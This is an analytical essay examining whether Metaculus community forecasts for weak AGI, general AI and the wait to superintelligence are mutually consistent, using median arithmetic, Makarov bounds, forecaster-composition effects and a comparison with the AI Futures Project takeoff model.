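The forecast wait for a general superintelligence has fallen towards the forecast wait for an oracle. In September 2024 the median for the gap question was 27 months longer than the median for the oracle. By late October 2025 it was 10 months longer, at 32.6 months against 22.4. Users seem to have become more confident that an AI able to answer any question would soon be followed by one able to do everything else, though the number of people who had forecast on the oracle question rose only from about 230 to 240 over that year.

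Adding the two forecast waits to the weak-AGI median of 28 October 2025 gives an oracle in August 2029 and a general superintelligence in June 2030. The separate forecast for general AI was June 2033. Only the general superintelligence is out of order, because it would arrive three years before general AI.

Users have also forecast directly which of the two superintelligences will come first, in Haifisch's yes-or-no question *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence*. In September 2024, with 149 forecasters, the community forecast was 77% that the oracle would come first, and the plain average of their answers was 70%. The waits forecast that month, 20.8 months for the oracle and 48 for the general system, put the two in the same sensible order.

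The later halves of the forecasts are less consistent. If any general superintelligence also counts as an oracle, since it can answer questions, then an oracle must arrive no later than a general superintelligence. So if users give a 75% chance of a general superintelligence within 135 months of weak AGI, they must give at least a 75% chance of an oracle in that time, and the upper quartile for the oracle can be at most 135 months.

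In November 2024 the forecasts were consistent with this rule, with upper quartiles of 119 months for the oracle and 142 for the general system. In late October 2025 they violated it, because the oracle's upper quartile was 159 months and the general system's was 135. Unlike subtracting medians, this comparison involves no approximation, because the two waits start from the same event, and if one can never be longer than the other, its quartiles cannot be higher.

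The forecasts may still be consistent if an oracle is defined as a system that only answers questions. Under that definition, a general superintelligence could come first. This possibility may account for part of the 23% probability that the community forecast left for other outcomes, though the chance of a tie may also contribute. A company that already had a general superintelligence would have little reason to build a more limited one, so an oracle might then not arrive for decades, if ever.

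## Whether the three forecasts can all be held at once

One forecaster could hold all three of the October 2026 Metaculus forecasts without contradiction, though they are hard to reconcile. The median dates are September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for general AI, and the median wait from weak AGI to superintelligence is 28.1 months. Because general AI comes no later than superintelligence, the forecaster must also give at least a 50% chance that general AI follows weak AGI within 28.1 months. This is possible even though the two median dates are 38 months apart, but only with certain beliefs about which possible dates for weak AGI go with which possible dates for general AI.

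### Medians do not subtract, but averages do

Leong compared the forecasts in *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* One commenter replied that the median "is not a linear function", so even consistent forecasters can give figures that seem to disagree.

Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | Weak AGI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026 | 2028 | 24 months |
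| B | 2028 | 2032 | 48 months |
| C | 2034 | 2036 | 24 months |

The median date is 2028 for weak AGI and 2032 for general AI, so the medians are 48 months apart. But the gap is 24 months in two of the three futures, so the median gap is 24 months. The forecaster has made no mistake. The two figures differ because both median dates come from future B, which has the longest gap.

Averages do subtract. The average date is 2029⅓ for weak AGI and 2032 for general AI, a difference of 32 months, and the average of the three gaps is also 32 months. With W for the date of weak AGI and G for the date of general AI, the rule is:

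average of (G − W) = average of G − average of W

The average gap equals the difference between the average dates, however the early and late dates are related. Comparing averages would therefore be a cleaner test than comparing medians, but the averages can't be calculated because each question's range is open-ended. In July 2025, users of Anthony's weak-AGI question put a 1.5% probability on dates after 2200. A February 2025 copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows 1.7% after 2199. Forecasters on these questions aren't asked how far beyond those years the date might fall.

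Those small percentages have a large effect on the averages. Moving the general-AI tail a century later would raise the average date by 20 months, and doing the same to the weak-AGI tail would raise its average by 18 months. Either change is bigger than the ten-month disagreement between the implied and stated gaps. The average for the gap question is even more sensitive, because 12.1% of the probability is above fifty years. Each extra century there would add twelve years to the average wait. If some of those users meant that superintelligence will never arrive, there is no finite average.

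### Subtracting one quartile from another

Medians are what Metaculus provides, along with quartiles, and the quartiles give some idea of whether the commenter's point is enough to explain the disagreement. These are the October 2026 figures from Metaculus:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| General AI | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |
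| Difference in months | 18 | 38 | 83 |
| Stated gap in months | 8.45 | 28.1 | 117 |

Subtracting the quartiles of two dates does not in general give the quartiles of the gap either, but it does under two conditions. The first is that both dates always fall at the same percentile of their forecasts, so if weak AGI arrives at its lower quartile, general AI does too. The second is that the gap grows steadily as the dates get later.

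Both conditions seem reasonable here. Most things that would delay weak AGI would also delay general AI, and the differences in the table grow from 18 months to 83. A forecaster who accepted both conditions would have a median gap of 38 months, the same as the difference between the medians. In the example with three futures, early dates for one event also went with early dates for the other, but the gap grew from 24 to 48 months and then shrank. Nothing in the October 2026 quartiles suggests that the gap shrinks like this. The commenter was right that the median gap need not equal the difference between the medians, but that alone doesn't explain the difference between 38 months and 28.

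In the bottom two rows of the table, the stated gap is shorter than the difference between the separate dates at the lower quartile and the median, but longer at the upper quartile. If users simply expected faster progress when they answered the gap question, all three figures should be shorter. We would expect a wider spread if early dates for weak AGI did not reliably go with early dates for general AI, because some early arrivals of weak AGI would then precede a very late general AI, and some late ones would come just before it.

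In October 2025, by contrast, the stated gap was shorter than the gap implied by the dates at both quartiles and the median. The quartiles of Metaculus's weak-AGI forecast were 9 April 2026 and May 2031. Subtracting its lower quartile, median and upper quartile from those of the general-AI forecast gives about 30, 68 and 169 months, while the stated gap was 9.5, 32.8 and 135 months. A looser link between the dates can still produce those figures, but it has to account for a larger discrepancy.

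### Seven futures that fit every figure

To get a median gap of 28 months from these dates, a forecaster has to believe that a late weak AGI would often be followed quickly by general AI. A simple joint distribution with this pattern consists of seven equally likely futures:

| Weak AGI | General AI | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | 4 November 2027 | 28.1 |
| 23 September 2026 | 26 March 2028 | 18.1 |
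| 15 January 2027 | 15 October 2036 | 117 |
| 3 September 2027 | 3 September 2045 | 216 |
| 1 January 2028 | 8 November 2030 | 34.2 |
| 1 November 2029 | 1 March 2030 | 4 |
| 1 November 2031 | 15 July 2032 | 8.45 |

When seven equally likely values are sorted from smallest to largest, the second is the lower quartile, the fourth is the median and the sixth is the upper quartile. The second, fourth and sixth weak-AGI dates are the ones from Metaculus. The sorted general-AI dates are November 2027, March 2028, March 2030, November 2030, July 2032, October 2036 and September 2045, and the second, fourth and sixth again match the Metaculus dates. The sorted gaps are 4, 8.45, 18.1, 28.1, 34.2, 117 and 216 months, and the second, fourth and sixth match the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the stated gap.

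Every row of the table has the dates in the right order, with general AI after weak AGI. The first weak-AGI date has already passed, but Metaculus users had given weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 23 September 2026. If superintelligence arrives at the same time as general AI in each future, the table reproduces all nine figures that Metaculus gives for the three questions.

The median gap is short only because of how the dates are paired. If the same fourteen dates are paired in order, the earliest with the earliest and the latest with the latest, the median gap is 38 months. The average gap is 61 months either way, by the rule for averages. So a forecaster who shortens the typical gap has to lengthen other gaps by the same total. In the table, the extra months are in the third and fourth futures, where weak AGI arrives in 2027 and general AI takes ten or eighteen years more.

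Matching only the median requires a smaller departure from pairing early AGI dates with early superintelligence dates. With that pairing, and with gaps spread evenly between the quartiles, about 37% of the probability is on gaps below 28.1 months. For the median to be 28.1 months, that share must be 50%, so about 13 percentage points must move from longer gaps to shorter ones. For the October 2025 forecasts, the same calculation puts about 27% below the stated gap, so about 23 points must move.

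Another commenter on Leong's post suspected "unexploited arbitrage opportunities", meaning that if Metaculus were a market, a trader could profit whatever happened. The seven futures are evidence against that. If a market priced bets on the three questions at these medians and quartiles, a forecaster with beliefs like those in the table would consider every price fair, and no combination of fairly priced bets can be sure to make money.

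### A general test for any two dates

Finding a table by hand shows that one particular set of figures is consistent, but a more general method can also show when figures are inconsistent. The mathematician A. N. Kolmogorov asked how much the separate distributions of two uncertain quantities constrain the distribution of their sum. G. D. Makarov and, independently, L. Rüschendorf answered in 1982, according to *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024). The resulting limits, usually called the Makarov bounds, also apply to differences, because a difference is the sum of one quantity and the negative of the other, as *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) explains.

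Medical researchers studying smoking in pregnancy face the same problem as readers of Metaculus. They can learn how birth weights vary among babies whose mothers smoked and among babies whose mothers did not, but they cannot observe the same baby's weight in both cases. Kim (2014), in *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions*, used the bounds to study how much smoking reduces the birth weight of individual babies. The dates of weak AGI and general AI correspond to the two birth weights, and the gap between the dates corresponds to the effect of smoking.

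The separate forecasts can limit what the median gap could be. Suppose users were 80% sure that weak AGI would arrive by the end of 2028 and 80% sure that general AI would arrive after the end of 2034. The chance that at least one of these predictions is wrong would be at most 20% + 20% = 40%. There would therefore be at least a 60% chance that both are right, which would make the gap longer than six years. A median gap of 28 months would then be impossible, however the two dates were related.

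The general test repeats this reasoning at every date. Let F_W(t) be the probability that weak AGI has arrived by date t, and F_G(t) the probability that general AI has. A median gap of m months is possible only if, at every date t:

F_W(t − m) − F_G(t) ≤ ½

F_G(t) − F_W(t − m) ≤ ½

The first condition fails if the chance that weak AGI had already arrived m months before date t is more than 50 percentage points higher than the chance that general AI has arrived by date t. The gap is then more likely than not to be longer than m, so m is too short to be the median. The second condition fails if the chance for general AI is the higher one by more than 50 percentage points. The gap is then more likely than not to be shorter than m, so m is too long.

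If the forecasts pass the test, a suitable joint distribution exists, apart from the question of order. Zhang and Richardson proved that the bounds are the tightest possible without more information, though sometimes a joint distribution can get arbitrarily close to a bound but not reach it. For example, suppose a weak AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in 2027 and a general AI at any time in 2028. The average gap is one year, so the gap cannot always exceed a year, but the probability that it does can be arbitrarily close to 1 if the gap is very short in the remaining cases. This does not affect the test for a median, which allows some probability to lie exactly at m.

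### Applying the test to the forecasts

For the October 2026 forecasts, m is 28.1 months. Metaculus gives only the quartiles, which limit each probability to a range. Adding 28.1 months to the three weak-AGI dates gives 26 January 2029, 6 January 2030 and 4 March 2032. Together with the quartiles for general AI, these divide the calendar into seven periods:

| Date t | Chance of weak AGI 28.1 months earlier | Chance of general AI by t | Largest possible difference, in percentage points |
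|---|---|---|---|
| Before 26 March 2028 | 0–25% | 0–25% | 25 |
| To 26 January 2029 | 0–25% | 25–50% | 50 |
| To 6 January 2030 | 25–50% | 25–50% | 25 |
| To 8 November 2030 | 50–75% | 25–50% | 50 |
| To 4 March 2032 | 50–75% | 50–75% | 25 |
| To October 2036 | 75–100% | 50–75% | 50 |
| After October 2036 | 75–100% | 75–100% | 25 |

The difference never exceeds 50 percentage points, whatever the shape of the curves between the quartiles, so the forecasts pass the test. It can reach 50 only with very strange curves. In the fourth period, for example, the chance of weak AGI would have to jump to 75% while the chance of general AI was still 25%.

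The same method gives a range of possible medians, because limits on the probability of a gap can be converted into limits on its median, as *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) explains. Given the October 2026 quartiles, any median gap between about 12 and 50 months is certain to pass the test. The lower figure is the time from the upper quartile for weak AGI to the median for general AI, and the higher is the time from the lower quartile for weak AGI to the same median. Both 28 and 38 months are well inside this range, but the range is so wide that passing the test is weak evidence that the forecasts are sensible.

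For the October 2025 forecasts, any gap from about 25 to 86 months is certain to pass. The stated gap of 32.8 months was within that range, though much closer to the lower end, so the forecasts did not formally contradict each other even though the dates were 68 months apart.

The early 2023 forecasts might well have contradicted each other. A commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?* called the 11-year and ten-month gaps an inconsistency, but the only figures found from that time are medians, which are not enough to tell. Assuming the ten-month figure was not for an oracle, the forecasts would have been inconsistent if users had given, say, weak AGI an 80% chance by early 2031 and general AI only a 25% chance by ten months later. With flatter probability curves, the forecasts could have been consistent.

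The test does not require weak AGI to come before general AI. Beliefs in which general AI sometimes came years earlier would pass, as long as they matched the separate forecasts. This could make the test too easy to pass, so it matters whether the result changes when the order is required.

Kim solved this problem for smooth curves, assuming that smoking can reduce a baby's birth weight but never increase it. For forecasts, the equivalent assumption is that general AI never comes before weak AGI. This lowers the longest possible median gap but leaves the shortest unchanged. The rule for averages helps to explain why. A forecaster can make most gaps longer than average only by making a few much shorter, and the required order prevents any gap from falling below zero. Making most gaps shorter than average requires a few much longer ones, which the order doesn't limit. The stated gap on Metaculus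 is puzzling because it is too short, so requiring the correct order doesn't make it harder to explain.

### Adding superintelligence

The seven futures included no delay between general AI and superintelligence. Most people would expect some delay, and any delay makes the forecasts harder to reconcile.

If superintelligence comes k months after general AI in every future, the median wait from weak AGI to general AI has to be 28.1 − k months. A six-month delay would reduce it to 22.1 months. Changing four of the table's fourteen dates allows for this, and the table still matches all nine Metaculus figures. However, the probability that has to move rises from about 13% with no delay to about 20% with a six-month delay and 25% with a ten-month delay.

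For the median alone, the October 2026 quartiles allow a delay of up to about 16 months, because a median wait of 12 months for general AI is certain to pass the test. The lower quartile of the stated gap is a tighter limit, because users gave a 25% chance that superintelligence would arrive within 8.45 months of weak AGI. If general AI comes between the two, all three must arrive within 8.45 months in those futures. Someone who is sure that the step from general AI to superintelligence takes at least a year cannot agree with that quartile and also expect weak AGI to come first.

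There is more freedom at the long end of the distribution. The probability that users put on a wait of more than fifty years could represent futures in which general AI arrives in the 2030s and superintelligence takes another half-century, so it does not require general AI to be equally late. A forecaster can therefore combine a very short delay in most futures with a very long one in a few.

If superintelligence never comes before general AI, its median date cannot be earlier than the median for general AI, 8 November 2030. Adding the stated gap to the median for weak AGI gives a date of roughly January 2030, which is too early for Metaculus users to consistently hold as their median for superintelligence.

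The median date for superintelligence could be well after November 2030 without causing a contradiction. The test allows a median as late as March 2032, provided that the lower quartile is no later than early January 2030. The median dates for weak AGI and superintelligence would then be 54 months apart, even though the median gap was 28.1 months. But users would contradict themselves if they gave superintelligence less than a 25% chance of arriving by 4 March 2032. They give weak AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 1 November 2029, 28.1 months earlier, so they would be implying a chance of more than 50% that the gap is longer than its median. A future Metaculus question on the date of superintelligence would make this easy to check.

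### What a forecaster would have to believe

The October 2026 forecasts pass the test, so one person could hold all three without arithmetical contradiction. Whether the beliefs that reconcile them are plausible depends on what would make weak AGI arrive early or late.

The usual reasons for delay apply to both dates. In October 2025, the factors listed on Anthony's weak-AGI page included slow power-grid connections and permits, and export controls on advanced chips, although nobody had voted for that entry. A shortage of electricity or chips would delay general AI at least as much as weak AGI. If most of the uncertainty came from such causes, an early date for weak AGI would usually mean an early date for general AI, and the median gap would be near 38 months.

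The weak-AGI tests provide a reason for the opposite pattern. If developers neglect Montezuma's Revenge or the rule about SAT exams, the weak-AGI criteria could be met late, with general AI following soon after. Weak AGI could also arrive many years before general AI if a developer trains a network narrowly on the four tests. If technicalities like these largely determine the date of weak AGI, knowing that date helps little in predicting the date of general AI, and a short median gap with a wide spread is reasonable.

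Reconciling the October 2026 medians would mean moving 13% of the probability. For that, general AI would have to follow soon after weak AGI in roughly half of the futures where weak AGI arrives after November 2029. A forecaster who had thought about the tests might believe that, but they would also have to believe that superintelligence would arrive at almost the same time as general AI, which is less plausible. The October 2025 forecasts required moving nearly twice as much probability, even with no delay before superintelligence, and allowed a delay of only about eight months, compared with sixteen in the October 2026 forecasts.

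Nobody on Metaculus needs to have held any of these beliefs, because different people may have produced the three medians.

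## Who forecasts, and how forecasts age

The gap question had 357 forecasters in October 2026, about a fifth as many as either date question. At least about four-fifths of the forecasters on each date question had therefore not forecast the gap directly. The mismatch between the implied gap and the direct forecast could exist even if every forecaster were consistent. Other possible causes are old forecasts, weak rewards, misread questions and the difference between asking for a date and asking for a number of months.

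### Different people on different questions

One commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* thought the people forecasting on each question might have noticeably different ideas about AI, and that some might not know about the other questions. In October 2025, a user could easily have missed one of them. The gap question's page on Metaculus listed two related questions, the oracle-gap forecast and the weak-AGI forecast, which gave the date from which the months were counted. It did not list the general-AI forecast, whose date conflicted with the gap question's answer.

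The same thing has happened with other Metaculus forecasts. The forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* collected forecasts of disasters that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. One reader noticed that the separate risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens, added up to about 14%, roughly the forecast for a disaster of any kind. The reader asked whether this meant forecasters saw little danger from unknown causes. Another commenter advised against that conclusion, because different users predict on each question and the results can be "fairly inconsistent". A Metaculus representative agreed that the questions had different forecasters.

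A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose everyone agrees that weak AGI will arrive on 1 January 2028, and that general AI and superintelligence will arrive together some time later. Fast forecasters think the wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 months. Slow forecasters think it is equally likely to be anything from 24 to 240 months. They all enter general-AI dates that match their waits, so nobody is inconsistent. The community median depends on the mix:

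| Share of fast forecasters | Median wait |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20 months |
| 50% | 24 months |
| 46% | 40 months |
| 40% | 60 months |

Once fast forecasters are in the minority, the median rises quickly as their share falls, because the slow forecasters' probability is spread thinly over 18 years. If fast forecasters had 49% of the weight on the gap question, its median would be 28 months, and if they had 46.5% on the general-AI question, its median would be 38 months, as in October 2026. Shares of about 48% and 37% would give the October 2025 medians of 33 and 68 months.

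The groups are invented, but an even mix of them has quartiles of 12 and 132 months, not far from the real quartiles of 8.45 and 117. The real forecast is nearly as sensitive. Moving 3 to 5 percentage points of probability from short waits to long ones would raise the October 2026 median on the gap question to 38 months. The number of points depends on how the probability is spread between the median and the upper quartile. In October 2025, closing the difference would have taken 9 to 13 points.

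### Signs of a divided crowd

In July 2025, Metaculus users gave a 12.1% probability to a gap of more than fifty years, although the median was only 30 months. This may reflect two camps of forecasters, but one very uncertain person could produce a similar forecast. Metaculus users build their forecasts from bell-shaped curves called logistic distributions. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the wait by the same amount, a single logistic curve with the same median and upper quartile would put 8.5% above fifty years.

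The actual forecast had more probability at both ends than a single curve would. Users put 1.2% on a gap of less than a day, while a curve fitted to the median and lower quartile would put 0.3% there. The oracle-gap question on Metaculus had the same pattern in February 2025. Users put 3.1% below one day, compared with 0.5% for a single curve, and 14.6% above the question's thirty-year limit, compared with 12.2%. Adding together the curves of people who disagree produces this pattern, but one person entering several curves can too, so the tails are only modest evidence of disagreement among users.

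New forecasters alone could have produced the fall in the median on Metaculus's gap question. The median fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 29.9 the following July, while the number of forecasters rose from 283 to 320. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, so if nobody else had revised a forecast, the 37 newcomers would have carried about two-thirds of the total weight. The November forecast put about 43% of the probability below 29.9 months. An average of 53% among the newcomers, only ten points more, would have been enough to produce the new median.

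The general-AI question gained about 300 forecasters between February and October 2025. By October, when the median was more than three years later than in February, these new forecasters could have accounted for nearly all the weight in it. This might explain why, in the summer of 2025, general AI seemed to be getting further away while superintelligence seemed to be getting closer to weak AGI. People who expected slow progress may have joined the general-AI question while people who expected slightly faster progress joined the other, without anyone holding both views.

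The question pages don't show who these newcomers were or how many people forecast on both questions. There is also no obvious reason why the general-AI question would have attracted slow forecasters in 2025 and lost their influence in 2026. One guess is that people interested in superintelligence are more likely both to answer the gap question and to expect a fast transition, which would make the stated gap shorter than the implied one, as it usually has been.

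### When one forecast changes and another does not

Another commenter on Leong's post pointed out that people forget to update their forecasts. Metaculus acknowledges that users who don't update may score poorly because they lacked time rather than good judgement.

A forecaster who starts out consistent can become inconsistent by updating only one question. Suppose a user expects weak AGI in January 2028, general AI and superintelligence in July 2030, and therefore a gap of 30 months:

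| What the user does | Weak AGI | General AI | Months between dates | Gap entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters all three forecasts | January 2028 | July 2030 | 30 | 30 |
| Hears good news and updates only weak AGI | January 2027 | July 2030 | 42 | 30 |
| Later updates general AI too | January 2027 | July 2029 | 30 | 30 |
| Hears of a setback and updates only weak AGI | January 2029 | July 2029 | 6 | 30 |

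The mismatch appears, disappears and then reverses, although the user's view of the gap never changes. If many users update the weak-AGI question first when AI advances quickly, the implied gap will be too long until they update the general-AI question too.

Forecasts of dates also become outdated when there is no news. A 2024 forecast that gives weak AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 needs correcting once 2025 has passed without it, while a forecast of 30 months between two future events may still be reasonable. Failure to update forecasts affects the weak-AGI question most, because people expected weak AGI sooner and so put more probability on dates that have now passed. This keeps the question's median too early and tends to make the implied gap too long.

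The record only partly supports this explanation. Updating one question late can't easily explain why the two dates moved in opposite directions between October 2025 and July 2026. An overdue correction also doesn't fully explain the changes in the general-AI date. It was September 2032 in mid-March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, but had moved back to February 2033 by June.

It is also unclear whether users neglected the gap question more than the others. It received only two comments in the year to October 2026, compared with 117 for the weak-AGI question. But its number of forecasters grew by about 8%, from 332 to 357, compared with roughly 6% for weak AGI. Metaculus estimates that a community forecast changes substantially when about the square root of the number of forecasters make new or updated forecasts. For the gap question, that is about 19 people, fewer than the 25 who joined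 that year.

### A quarter of the probability in the past

On 26 October 2026, the weak-AGI question was still open, but a quarter of the forecast probability was on dates before 23 September. Some forecasters may not have updated their forecasts, or may have believed that a system had already passed the tests.

Forecasts left unchanged since before October 2025 can account for only part of the 25%. About 100 people joined the question over the following year. Even if theirs were the only new or revised forecasts, the older ones would have only about 30% of the weight. In October 2025, about a third of the older forecasts' probability was on dates before 23 September 2026, so they would contribute about 10 percentage points. The other 15 points, roughly, must have come from forecasts entered or revised within the year, though some of those may also have been several months old.

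This can also happen when few people are following a question. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge in* (2021) asks when an AI will learn the game in less than 30 minutes. In December 2024 it had only 58 forecasters, and its lower quartile was already four months in the past. In March 2025 the quartile was still July 2024. By mid-May it had jumped to March 2025, although only two more people had joined. Old forecasts seem the likelier cause, but a few users may have thought that an AI had already learned the game that quickly.

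Some evidence suggests that people consider weak AGI nearly or completely achieved. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about an OpenAI agent that can use a computer, describes the weak-AGI question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, but still open because one unified system has to learn Montezuma's Revenge. Blockchain News reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted in February 2026 that AI had already met several of the milestones. Neither source reports that one system has passed all four tests, so they are better evidence that people expect weak AGI soon than that it had arrived by September.

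A more innocent explanation is the shape of the forecasts. A user who expects weak AGI in about a year, but is unsure, may draw a wide bell curve that extends into the past. Cutting it off at today's date takes extra work, because the user has to add more curves. Metaculus also adds a small flat amount to every user's curve to prevent extreme scores, but this totals only about 1% of the probability across the whole range, far too little to explain why a quarter of the probability is in the past.

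If the probability on dates that have already passed is a mistake, correcting it could easily change the ten-month mismatch. If probability is spread evenly between the quartiles, about 27% of the weak-AGI forecast was on dates before 26 October. Removing that part and scaling up the rest would move the median from September 2027 to November 2028. If users didn't change the general-AI forecast, the implied gap would fall from 38 to 24 months, shorter than the stated gap of 28.1 months.

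But anyone who learns that weak AGI is later than expected should probably expect general AI later too. If each early date for weak AGI goes with an equally early date for general AI, removing the same share of both forecasts would move general AI to early 2034 and increase the implied gap to 63 months. Correcting old forecasts could therefore remove the mismatch if users correct only the weak AGI forecast, or make it much worse if they correct both.

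### Few rewards for fixing a mismatch

Weak incentives help mismatches between forecasts last, but they don't favour either a longer or a shorter gap. One commenter on Leong's post thought Metaculus might have too few users, with too little motivation, to remove such mismatches.

The rules for medals give users little reason to try hard on questions with distant closing dates. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, each question counts towards accuracy medals only in the period that includes its scheduled closing date, even if it closes early. The weak-AGI question is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200, so an accurate forecast would count towards medals awarded around then, even if weak AGI arrived in 2027.

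This rule prevents optimists from getting undeserved early credit. In Metaculus' example, ten five-year questions each have a 50% chance of being answered yes this week, and will otherwise be answered no after five years. An optimist who gave 99% on all of them would look excellent next week, when only the yes answers had counted. Waiting for all ten is fair, but on a question lasting 180 years it means no one now alive would be rewarded for their forecast. People who write questions can still earn credit each year for the users who forecast on their questions that year.

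Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which count only the forecasts standing at one moment. That moment was 20 January 2020 for the weak-AGI question and 31 December 2021 for the gap question, so people who first forecast a question after its date can't earn a spot score on it. When explaining its scoring rules, Metaculus considered ranking users on the forecasts they held when 10% of a question's lifetime had passed, which would free them from updating constantly. For the weak-AGI question, the 10% point is in 2038.

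In the discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, someone quoted a user's half-joking strategy of entering the lowest possible probability on a question about human extinction by 2100, because nobody would collect points if humanity died out. Another replied that there was only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that, in 2100, Metaculus would still exist and the user would be alive and care about the points. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh such an unlikely reward.

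That is a good reason not to suspect widespread cheating on the AGI questions, but it also shows that their accuracy depends mostly on goodwill. If anyone did use the extinction strategy on the gap question, it would probably lengthen the stated gap, because users who cared only about futures in which people survived to count points might favour a slower and perhaps safer transition. The strategy therefore probably doesn't explain why the stated gap is too short.

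Even a user who cares about the mismatch can do little to correct it. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a complaint that users "can't size" their bets, so an expert counts for no more than someone guessing. This limit slows the correction of obvious mistakes. It doesn't necessarily make forecasts worse, because it also stops someone who is confident and wrong from dominating the result.

### Answering the title

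Some forecasters suspect that most regular Metaculus users check how a question's definition differs from its title, while others doubt it. At least some people read the detailed criteria. On a Manifold market about the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet 500 units of play money on No because of the requirements for Montezuma's Revenge and a unified system.

A user who skips the gap question's criteria may count from something more impressive than weak AGI. Suppose someone expects an AI to pass the weak-AGI tests in January 2028, expects what they personally call AGI in January 2029, and expects superintelligence in January 2031. The correct gap is 36 months, but counting from their own idea of AGI gives 24. Their direct forecast would then differ from the gap implied by their separate dates, unless they also ignored the criteria on the weak-AGI question.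 In that case they would enter January 2029 for weak AGI, and the implied gap would also be 24 months.

Misreading the general-AI question would instead lengthen the implied gap. The question's title could suggest a machine able to replace people in nearly every job, which may take longer to build than one that passes the four tests. A user with that machine in mind would enter a later date for general AI. Misreadings of different questions could therefore affect the two gaps in opposite directions.

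Both mistakes would produce a mismatch in the direction observed, but there is no good evidence of how common they are. Misreading could explain the changes in the mismatch since 2024 only if its frequency varied a great deal from one group of newcomers to the next.

### Asking for months or for a date

People might give different answers depending on whether they are asked how long something will take or when it will happen. There is no known experiment in which the same people answered these AGI questions in both formats, so any effect on Metaculus is uncertain.

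The slider on the gap question could plausibly have shortened users' forecasts. It runs from 0.033 months (about one day) to 600 months, and a lower limit above zero suggests a logarithmic scale. The middle of the slider would then be about four and a half months, compared with 300 on a linear scale. If users tend to stay near the middle, a logarithmic slider would lead them to forecast a shorter gap. The October 2026 median of 28.1 months would be about 69% of the way along it, so users were willing to move past the middle, but they might have moved further on a different scale.

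Date sliders could have a similar effect, since the general-AI question allows dates up to the end of 2199. If forecasters were drawn towards the middle of an ordinary calendar scale, both dates would be later. The implied gap would lengthen only if the superintelligence date moved more than the general-AI date.

The oracle-gap question doesn't settle whether the format affects forecasts. Its upper limit and median are both lower, but users also have good reason to expect an oracle before a general superintelligence. A proper test would randomly assign people to forecast the same event on different scales, or to give either a date or a number of months. Without such a test, the format remains a possible explanation for a fairly constant difference, but not for one that grew and shrank while the ranges stayed the same.

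### Which explanation fits best

Differences in who forecasts on each question explain the most about the mismatch between the implied and direct gaps. A small difference between the groups is enough to produce the mismatch of October 2026, because so much of the probability is spread over long waits. The mismatch can also grow or shrink as forecasters come and go, even if the questions stay the same. The fall in the general-AI upper quartile from 2045 to 2036 fits a loss of influence by forecasters who expect slow progress, although the same people may have changed their minds. The weakness of this explanation is that it can fit almost any change in the forecasts when nobody knows who made them.

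Old forecasts tend to make the weak-AGI median too early and the implied gap too long. In October 2026, the weak-AGI forecast still included some probability on dates that had already passed, which suggests that some old forecasts were still affecting the median. A wave of updates to the general-AI forecast could also explain part of the narrowing. But old forecasts don't easily explain why the general-AI date moved later in 2025 while the stated gap became shorter.

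The explanation that forecasters answer a question's title ranks third because it predicts the direction of the mismatch correctly but not how the mismatch changes. Question format ranks lower because it is unclear whether it makes the forecast dates earlier or later. Weak incentives can't cause a particular mismatch by themselves, but they make the other causes more likely to last, especially forecasts that nobody updates and differences between groups of forecasters.

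Metaculus could test this ranking by recalculating all three medians using only people with recent forecasts on every question. If the mismatch disappeared, the likely cause would be different forecasters or old forecasts. If it remained, the more likely cause would be how people understand the questions or how Metaculus asks them.

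## Other forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence

Few people outside Metaculus have published a forecast of the time from AGI to superintelligence. The most detailed come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. One of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, has forecast both the length of this interval and the dates of AGI and superintelligence. The length he gives is close to the 28.1 months that Metaculus users forecast directly, but the gap between his dates is twice the length he gives.

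### How the AI Futures Project models the interval

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) published the group's first model, in *Takeoff Forecast*, alongside the scenario. They assumed that an AI able to do the work of the best human coder would arrive in March 2027. For each later milestone, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI help and how much AI would speed them up. For example, they estimated that humans alone would take 19 years to go from an AI that matches the best researchers to one that far surpasses them. In their simulation, AI made research 25 times faster at the start of that step and 250 times faster at the end, which cut the time to about four months.

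The median forecast for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The starting date was fixed at March 2027, when the superhuman coder was assumed to arrive, so the median wait is exactly the difference between the two dates, 13 months.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this forecast in December 2025. It has three stages:

1. AI learns to do all of a leading company's coding. The model extrapolates the length of coding task that AI can complete, and adjusts for changes in computing power, staff and AI's own help with research. The stage ends with an "automated coder", which can replace the company's whole coding staff.
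2. AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends when AI can replace the human researchers as well.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers until it reaches superintelligence.

The length of the third stage depends largely on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. Let b be the length of one doubling divided by the length of the previous doubling. If the first doubling takes six months and b is 0.7, ten doublings take about 19 months, and even an endless series would finish within 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months. If b is 1.2 instead, ten doublings take 13 years.

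In the older model, b was about 0.7. In the new one, its median is 1.2 if only research taste improves, although more computing power and better coding also help. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. Because b is uncertain and a small change in it can lengthen the wait from a year or two to more than a decade, there is good reason for any forecast of the interval to have a long upper tail.

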